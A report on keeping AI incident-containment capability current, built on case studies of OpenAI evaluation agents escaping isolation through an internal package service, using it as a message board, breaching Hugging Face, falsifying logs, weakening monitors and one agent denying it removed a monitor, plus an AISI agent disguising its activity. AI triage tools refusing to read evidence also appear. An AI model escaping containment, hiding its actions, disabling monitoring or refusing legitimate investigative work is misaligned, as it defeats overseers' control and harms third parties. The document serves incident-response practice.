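# Keeping the ability to contain AI incidents up to date as agents, attacks and staff change

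## What it takes to contain an AI incident, and why that ability goes out of date

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so it can act over many steps instead of only answering questions. It can read files, run programs, send messages and log in to accounts, often faster than a person could follow. Organisations increasingly use agents in mission-critical environments, as CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted in May when it and agencies from four other countries published guidance on adopting agents.

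If an agent does damage nobody asked for, or an attacker takes it over, somebody has to contain the incident. This means stopping it from spreading by halting the agent, cutting its access and removing what it left behind. Containment capability is the tested ability of particular people, tools and procedures to do this in time. An organisation can lose that ability while its plan still looks complete, for example when the engineer who knew the shutdown procedure takes another job, or when the agents move to a platform the procedure does not cover.

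### The AI system as target, the AI agent as source

Computer security had a definition of an incident long before agents existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general guidance on incidents as Special Publication 800-61. The current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition from US federal law. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or one that violates law, security policy or the rules of acceptable use. The definition also includes imminent dangers and violations.

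An AI system can be either the target or the source of an incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a talk at a NIST workshop, proposed separating the two. In an attack on AI, someone steals the model, poisons the data it learns from, or plants instructions in text that it will read (prompt injection). In what they call an AI-induced incident, the system's use or malfunction causes harm although nobody has broken its security. This category includes both criminals misusing a chatbot and the case that matters most for containment, an agent that goes beyond what its operator allowed.

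Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident requires harm. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), written for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, also counts potential harm. A case from July 2026 falls between the two definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents simulated security challenges, in an exercise that it said involved seven models and 122 runs. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, one agent proposed harmful code to a project outside the test, and a reviewer there rejected it. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under another identity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects. This was an incident by Brennen's definition, but someone who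 requires actual harm might call it a near-miss, an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. US agencies use a narrower term, "control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator set.

The person on duty often can't tell in time whether an agent was hijacked or went astray by itself. A hijacked agent starts as the target of an attack and minutes later is a source of harm, so from the outside the two cases may look the same. The first steps of the response are the same in both, but the investigation afterwards differs because there may be no intruder to find. Brennen cites a count of 169 publicly reported AI failures between 1988 and 2021, of which 95 per cent involved no attacker. The count ends before today's agents, so it is a poor guide to how often attackers are involved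 now, but it is a reason not to build a response plan around finding an intruder.

### The parts of the capability, and how each fails unnoticed

Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that helps customers through security incidents, and his *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) describes problems he sees often. In the programme of the same workshop, published by NIST (2026), he wrote that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans. He gives no counts, so how common the gaps are remains a practitioner's impression, but they are specific enough to check for.

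No other part of the response can start until an incident is detected. Detecting one that involves an agent depends on records that older systems did not produce, such as the prompts the agent received, the tools it used and the steps that led it to each action. Saul finds customers who never collected these records, and nobody can collect them afterwards. If someone launches a new agent on a new platform and its logs go somewhere the monitoring software does not read, the daily number of alerts does not change, so it looks as if nothing is wrong. Nelson and colleagues recommend regular manual reviews of logs that automation cannot monitor well enough. They also want a way for outsiders to report that an organisation's systems are attacking them, which matters for agents because the victim may well be the first to know.

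A person then has to decide what to do, and decision rights set out who may order a run paused, a system isolated or work resumed. A sample chart in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, has an engineer carry it out, and requires that the legal department be consulted first. Even a correct chart can fail if the commander is on a flight and has no deputy. A chart can also go out of date when an agent's work changes. If an agent that once sorted support tickets starts to handle customer payments, a commander who used to stop it without hesitation may now want the finance director's agreement, and nobody has written down how to reach the finance director on a Sunday. Saul's remedy is to settle in advance what each way of stopping a system would cost the business and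 who has the authority to accept that cost.

Carrying out the order then requires a stop mechanism, the technical means of halting an agent and revoking its access. Nobody can tell whether the mechanism still works just by looking at it. It may halt the process that ran the agents last spring while a newer scheduler starts them again. Even a mechanism that works may do damage. Saul describes customers who improvise, kill an agent mid-task and corrupt the systems that depend on it, so the response does more harm than the attacker. Staff who have seen that happen once will hesitate the next time.

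Stopping an agent achieves little if its credentials still work, because another copy of the agent or an attacker can use them. AI systems create many credentials, such as service accounts, access keys, tokens, and standing permissions between agents. Saul reports that these never appear in the inventories that response teams work from, so a team can revoke every credential on its list and still leave others active. He recommends a continuously updated inventory with a human owner for every credential and a tested revocation procedure.

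Switching a system off can destroy the record of what it was doing, while leaving it on to watch gives it time to do more. Nelson and colleagues say each organisation must decide how to balance these risks, and they warn that deliberate delay is dangerous. Brennen points out that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with it in the meantime. Organisations most often lose evidence because they don't keep it long enough. If a company deletes agent logs after 30 days and notices an incident 45 days after it happened, the relevant logs are gone even if logging worked perfectly. The agent in AISI's July tests edited the record of its own earlier activity, which is a reason to keep copies where no agent can reach them.

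All of this depends on trained staff, and a training record is weak evidence that they can contain an incident. It lists who attended, but not who could find the right console at three in the morning or who has lost permission to use it since the last reorganisation.

### Why the ability decays

Agents change, attack patterns change, and staff leave or forget. Any one of these can undo a capability that passed its last test.

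Agents probably change faster than attacks or staff. An operator might install a new model, connect it to two more tools and run forty copies instead of ten. Each is an ordinary product decision that nobody is required to report to the response team. If the response plan was written when the agent could only read a database, and the agent can now write to it, responders who follow the plan will stop the agent but won't undo its changes.

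Public tests give some idea of how quickly AI agents are improving at cyberattacks. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a complete attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a later round, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

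AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder test with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

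For containment, the running times matter more than the scores. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The time in which a defender could have stepped in therefore shrank by almost two-thirds from one version to the next. But the range had automated protection and no security team, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The test roughly indicates how much time such a team would have, but not how well it would use that time.

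Longer trends show the same pattern. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Help Net Security reported that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from 8 months to 4.7. Between annual drills, the horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

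In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that these curves describe real work. Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks the company's agents complete grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Naam may be right about ordinary office and research work, but a containment plan can go out of date without any gain in task length if the operator runs more copies of an agent.

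Attack patterns change partly because attackers get better models too. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. A playbook, the written procedure for responding to one kind of incident, becomes outdated when attacks change. For example, the main step in a playbook for stolen passwords is to reset the user's password. This would not stop an attack that uses instructions hidden in a document an agent reads, because the agent is acting on its own valid credentials. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget.

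A staff change can remove the ability to contain an incident. Suppose one engineer wrote the script that revokes the agents' credentials and ran it in the last drill. She moves to another team in March. Her successor can read the script but discovers during an incident in June that they don't have permission to run it. People who stay also lose the skill, though more slowly, and hospitals and nuclear plants have long had to manage this problem. The last item on Brennen's list of what a response policy should settle is who will revise the policy over time, and it is easy to leave blank.

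### The arithmetic of time to contain

Time to contain runs from an agent's first harmful action until it can do no more. It consists of the time to detect the incident, the time to decide what to do and the time to stop the agent. A simple formula connects it to the amount of activity that responders will have to trace and undo:

actions before containment = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

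Suppose a company runs ten agents, each taking two actions a minute, and its response team can contain an incident in 60 minutes. A year later, it runs fifty agents, each taking four actions a minute, with the same team and plan.

| Invented case | Actions per minute, all agents | Minutes to contain | Actions before containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Fifty faster agents, same plan | 200 | 60 | 12,000 |
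| Fifty faster agents, same total as before | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |

The same plan now produces a result ten times worse. To get back to the old total, the team would have to contain the incident in 6 minutes.

Suppose that 40 minutes of the hour go on detection, 15 on the decision and 5 on stopping the agents. The fifty agents would take 8,000 actions before anyone noticed and another 3,000 while staff decided what to do. To meet a target of 6 minutes, the company would have to shorten both detection and the decision, and it would have hardly any time for a telephone call. This is the case for letting software take some containment steps by itself, which Nelson and colleagues suggest organisations consider, provided that staff can still act by hand.

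AISI's July incident gives a real duration to compare with the invented ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the institute stopped its tests and isolated the affected systems within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That hour covers deciding and stopping, but the agent had begun before the detection, so the full time to contain the incident was longer.

The formula treats all actions alike, although deleting one backup can matter more than reading a thousand files. It also assumes a constant number of agents. If the ten agents in the example could start copies of themselves, and doubled in number after 20 minutes and again after 40, they would take 2,800 actions in the first hour instead of 1,200, most of them in the last 20 minutes. A minute of delay would then allow more actions late in the hour than at the start. The delay ends only when the agent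 can no longer act, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. OpenAI's early responses in 2026, for example, did not stay effective.

### The practices that keep it current

Organisations can check and restore the capability in several ways. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a scenario revealed in stages. Brennen's version is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system, and Saul advises including engineers and business owners. In a live drill, people and systems carry out the response, which can expose problems that a discussion would probably miss, such as the engineer's missing permission. A red team, human or AI, tests the defences by attacking the organisation with its authorisation. Retraining restores what staff have forgotten and prepares newcomers. A look-back review searches old logs for incidents that monitoring missed, and in a readiness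 audit someone from outside the response team checks that the capability exists and works. Exercises and incidents should both end in a written after-action report that lists what went right and wrong, the corrections, and who is responsible for them.

Most of this predates AI and is covered in general terms in SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces that guidance back to a 1991 NIST publication. The 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle in which a team prepared, dealt with the incident, and drew its lessons at the end. In the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues explain that this no longer suits because incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons left until the end arrive too late. They want organisations to share lessons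 as soon as they identify them, and they give exercises and tests their highest priority. They also dropped the detailed instructions of earlier editions because the details now change too often for a single static publication to keep up.

Guidance for AI builds on this document. The Coalition for Secure AI arranges its framework by the phases of the 2025 revision and adds AI-specific tasks to each, such as keeping inventories of models and prompts. NIST has yet to write much of its own AI-specific guidance. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon announced two lines of work, one to update the existing practices for attacks on AI and the other to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, which would include agents that exceed their limits.

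## OpenAI in 2026: early responses that did not hold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had already found the same kind of behaviour three times in the previous six weeks. The agents continued after the first two discoveries, and the repair OpenAI made after the third lasted about two days.

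OpenAI reconstructed these weeks in a technical report of 26 August, often to the minute. Most public knowledge of the response comes from this report, and so from the company whose conduct is in question. OpenAI also had legal reasons to word the report carefully. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week. The report's admissions are therefore probably reliable, but its claims about how well things work now need more checking.

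The agents in July were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and use a security flaw in a program. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. But they could all fetch software from an internal package service, and most of their ways out went through it.

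### Two warnings before July

On 12 May an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. At about that time an internal team noticed an agent on the message board and some of the internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say how it responded.

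The team had seen a small control incident. People who train models routinely see odd behaviour, and when an agent cheats on a task, they usually treat it as a research problem, correct the task and move on. That response makes sense as long as the cheating stays inside one run. It became outdated when agents began leaving each other messages, because any agent could then learn a trick that another had discovered.

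An up-to-date playbook would have listed unauthorised internet access as a reason to call the security team, even if it did no damage. It would also have required a review of past activity. The logs already showed that an agent had written a file to the service on 20 April and that an escape attempt had failed on 8 May.

A clearer warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

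This is the hardest of the decisions to defend, and OpenAI gives no reasons for it. The attack traffic may have looked like normal test activity, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. The advice would also look more ordinary if staff had handled dozens of similar harmless alerts that month, but OpenAI doesn't report the number. By then, however, the responders had looked well beyond the alert and knew that agents that should have been working alone were communicating and using a shared service to move through the network.

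A playbook written for such agents would require staff to check whether the activity had stayed within the operator's limits, and to pause the run if it had not or if nobody knew. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's evaluation somewhat. Instead, the agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days, and on 29 June they began to run their own programs on the service.

### A rebuild that held for 47 hours

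The agents' traffic brought the package service down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the shared credential that the agents had abused and with the known weak points blocked. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed later that day. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

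At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came online. They had found another flaw, which nobody had known about. By 16:01 they had a new message board.

The responders on 5 and 6 July treated the package service as the target of an attack and left the source alone. That source was a model, which OpenAI itself started again. Their work was quick and orderly as a response to a compromised server, and it might well have been enough against an intruder who depended on that one weakness. But the model had gone through training in the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed, and agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Clearing the service deleted the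 old messages, but agents that had learned to look for a place to leave messages soon made another.

OpenAI writes that neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge on 5 July, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the report, describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of the rebuild. The evidence still existed because the responders had preserved the old storage. A current playbook would have included steps to look up earlier alerts about the same system and read what the agents had written there before anyone approved a restart.

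It would also have required a trial. The agents must have regained internet access within little more than a day of the restart, so a one-day trial of the same model under close watch had a fair chance of showing that they could still get out. It could still have missed this, because a small trial gives agents fewer opportunities than the full evaluation, which involved tens of thousands of them. US guidance has since addressed checks before a restart.

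OpenAI handled another restart that year more carefully. According to Enterprise DNA, a model built for long tasks kept trying to get around the limits of its test environment where earlier models had stopped and asked. OpenAI paused the model's deployment, wrote new tests based on the failure and rebuilt its containment before restoring access.

### Eleven days without an alert

The agents did most of their damage between 5 and 19 July, when OpenAI's timeline shows no alerts. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on 11 July agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server, and at 16:07 they ran their own command on one. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

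Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, which is how a company normally reacts when it thinks it may be a victim. For a company that runs thousands of agents with their cyber safeguards off, a current playbook would also include checking whether the agent might be one of its own. This is easier to see in hindsight, since many other people could have been running an agent against Hugging Face that week. Still, searching OpenAI's own outgoing traffic for Hugging Face addresses would have taken little effort.

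The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. If responders had stopped the runs within half an hour of the alert, they would have done so more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

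However, the responders did not know at first that the alert was related to ExploitGym, and a rule to stop quickly helps only if staff can tell what to stop. They seem to have assumed that they could investigate first and stop the agents afterwards. That works when an intruder needs days to move through a network, but these agents needed hours. A playbook that allowed for this would pause every high-risk run connected to the affected service and determine later which runs were not involved.

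Containment took at least 281 hours from the renewed internet access on 8 July, and 276 of those hours passed before detection. Even an instant decision on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier.

The first orders did not stop every run. In the early hours of 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and established the connection. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload involving that family of models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training,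 which had been running with little traffic.

OpenAI doesn't say whether this last checkpoint did any harm. Its existence shows that the list of running copies was incomplete when staff reported the shutdown done. Saul describes similarly incomplete credential inventories at AWS. The outdated assumption here was that the teams running a model know everywhere it runs. An up-to-date playbook would require a search of the computing clusters for surviving copies before anyone declared the shutdown complete.

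### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

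By one estimate, about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Stopping a single agent would therefore have achieved very little, and responders needed a way to halt the whole evaluation at once.

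The agents' activity against Hugging Face declined on 12 July, but apparently not because of anything OpenAI's responders did. Wijk and colleagues link the decline to the fact that many agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, and that the attack had found nothing useful for cheating. The intrusion might have lasted longer if those runs had been given larger budgets.

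The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in falsifying their records. OpenAI writes that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to do so affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The two accounts may describe different records. Until someone settles this, a responder should not rely on an agent's transcript alone to establish what it did.

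The investigation can't settle whether OpenAI responded well. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI defined, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and it excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The advice of 27 June, the restart of 7 July and the five and a half hours on 19 July have therefore had no outside check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

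OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary of the same day that they "should have". "Should have" seems fair for 27 June, when responders had the main facts. "Could have" may be enough for late May, since a single team had seen a few odd events that fitted no existing category of incident.

### The repairs, finished and unfinished

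In the August report, OpenAI describes how it is changing its incident response. It lists nearly all the measures under "Changes made", but writes about several in the future tense or as work in progress.

| Repair | Status at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and evaluation of frontier models | Running, with wider coverage to come |
| Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, with a pause expected unless staff can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | In force |
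| Severity-based escalation triggers | In development |
| Named response owners for misalignment incidents | Planned |
| Decision rights for pausing, isolating, notifying and restarting | Planned |
| A tool to halt evaluations across the company | In development |
| Automatic termination when paged staff do not answer | In development |

The listed measures match the failures well. Escalation triggers would have given the team in May a reason to call someone, and a rule on who approves restarts would have applied on 7 July. The halt tool is meant to let responders find evaluations by workload, agent type or task, an ability they lacked on 19 July.

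The 30-minute rule does the most to change the default, because someone now has to justify letting a run continue rather than justify stopping it, as on 27 June. At the July board's average rate, half an hour still leaves time for about 270 messages and files. OpenAI says its eventual goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The list does not include an inventory of running model copies, though the halt tool may come to serve as one. OpenAI also plans to have AI red teams attack its defences continuously, but the plan includes no drill in which staff practise a shutdown. A stop mechanism that nobody has rehearsed may fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did less than four weeks after it published the report.

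### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses AI models to read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI already used such monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in this incident.

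The claim is plausible. The agents reasoned openly about cheating and about accessing systems without permission. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were very interested in falsifying records of their actions but apparently not in disguising their reasoning.

The claim is also less demanding than it sounds. After the rebuild, agents regained internet access on 8 July, a little over three days before they took data from Hugging Face. A page could have arrived two days after they regained access and still have satisfied the claim. Even that late, it would have been useful, because the agents had not yet found the 14 exposed credentials.

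A larger problem is that OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied. It says it improved their ability to recognise the behaviour seen in July "using the hindsight of our investigation". A monitor adjusted this way should do well on the July transcripts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on something new. OpenAI also does not report a false alarm rate. In an evaluation where tens of thousands of agents are supposed to be writing attacks, a monitor could page the security team about hundreds of harmless runs along with the real escape, and tired staff might then dismiss the real alert. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim either, as Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

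Even a well-timed alert only starts the response. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the run continued.

### The Medicare portal and the run of 20 September

Two other incidents suggest how OpenAI performed once it had been warned. The earlier one began on 18 June, when an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened public files and some private ones. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (2026), Australian authorities said it reached no one's personal data. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, in a review of its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

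The notification came 84 days after the access. OpenAI did not know about the access for the first 54 days, until a look-back review found what live monitoring had missed. The other 30 days are harder to explain, because by 11 August OpenAI had already been through the Hugging Face incident, in which it contacted the victim on the day it found the victim's credentials. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had done, but a government can't check or secure its portal until it knows of the access. The August plan lists notification of affected parties among the decisions that still needed a clear owner, so the lack of one may have contributed to this delay.

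The review also showed that more had happened than OpenAI first disclosed. In an update to its first statement on 28 July, OpenAI mentioned a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. Mediafax reported that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that it expected the review to take several more months.

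The incident of 20 September is a better test of the repairs because it happened after them. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop that should then have ended the run failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it manually.

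Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the failure left staff confused about whether they should have stopped the run. An automatic stop solves some problems but can cause this one, because people who expect the software to act may take a run that is still going as a sign that somebody decided to let it continue. The reviewer's playbook should require whoever acknowledges a severe alert to confirm that the agent has stopped. The 30-minute rule should have settled the question anyway. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, staff overran the limit by about two hours.

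Detection time had fallen from eleven days in July to a quarter of an hour. This is the best evidence so far for OpenAI's claim about its monitoring, and it comes from an event that was new to the monitors. The time from alert to stop had improved much less, from over five and a half hours to about two and a half. AISI needed about an hour in its own July incident, which OpenAI says involved one of its models. The comparison is rough because the three events differed greatly in size.

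When OpenAI reviewed its logs after 20 September, it found that other agents had reached outside services by similar means and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. In some cases, the alert's assessment treated the agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it had not got out, although requests had left the isolated environment. Mediafax adds that OpenAI was revising its procedures for stopping runs.

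OpenAI handled the aftermath of the September incident differently from July, when it had restarted within two days with the same model. It had already lengthened its pauses in August, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had halted two weeks of training on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it stopped all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further by attacking it. It also decided never to resume training the model concerned.

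### October to December

On 23 October, about four weeks after the September pause became public, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which described stronger containment and discussed resuming frontier training. OpenAI had moved training and evaluation into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models still found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In early November, OpenAI announced another round of this testing with outside researchers.

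Monitoring had improved more than any other part of the response, but it also needed protection. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, reported two incidents inside the company in which coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one agent falsely denied removing a monitor. The September figure of 15 minutes holds only while the monitor is running, so the response plan should include a check that it is.

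In November the state of California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's statement that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". This is the plaintiff's count, and no court has tested it yet. OpenAI then announced agreements with four independent assessors, partly to meet commitments it had made in a White House accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, tests how quickly OpenAI's staff can stop a run after an alert.

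## Hugging Face, July 2026: responders whose AI tools refused the evidence

Hugging Face contained the July intrusion without help from OpenAI, the only company that could have switched the agents off. But its alerting system didn't call anyone over a weekend, and the AI models that responders first used to investigate refused to read the evidence.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, published two accounts of it: *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. No outside forensic team had confirmed the timeline when it appeared, as the Italian IT firm noze pointed out in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

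### A weekend without a page

The timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. noze gives the count for each day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
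| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face could not have seen all of this at the time. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents worked from a third party's server, and responders recovered logs from it only while they were stopping the intrusion. Much of Thursday's activity took place outside Hugging Face, so quiet probing gave its staff perhaps a day's warning before Saturday.

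According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday. By 22:43 they had administrator rights over several internal clusters, the groups of servers that run the company's services. A responder called at the start would have had six and a half hours to stop them from getting those rights.

Several security tools did pick up signs of the attack. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security events and pick out the important ones, and in its disclosure it credits this system with finding the compromise. But according to *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, the system rated the alerts too low to call the person on duty. noze writes instead that the signals were never connected during the attack. ZenML's account fits the disclosure better,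 but in either case nobody was called.

SANS, which trains security staff, blames alert rules designed for human attackers. These rules trigger on a single severe event, whereas the agents produced many minor ones. This explains Friday well but Saturday night less convincingly, because an unknown party gaining administrator rights over several clusters is a severe event whether the attacker is a human or an agent.

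The disclosure gives no hour for detection or any later step, only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. The agents' last recorded action came after responders had cut their network access. The time to contain was therefore just under 58 hours, counting from 04:38 on Saturday, when agents first took internal data from a production server. Detection probably took most of that time.

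### What responders closed and replaced

According to ZenML, responders found that the agents had entered through the service that processes uploaded datasets, shut it down and cut internal network access. By 16 July, three days after the agents' last action, Hugging Face had also fixed the flaws behind the break-in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. As a precaution, it had also begun to replace database credentials, signing keys, and keys for the private network and cloud accounts, even in clusters the agents had not entered.

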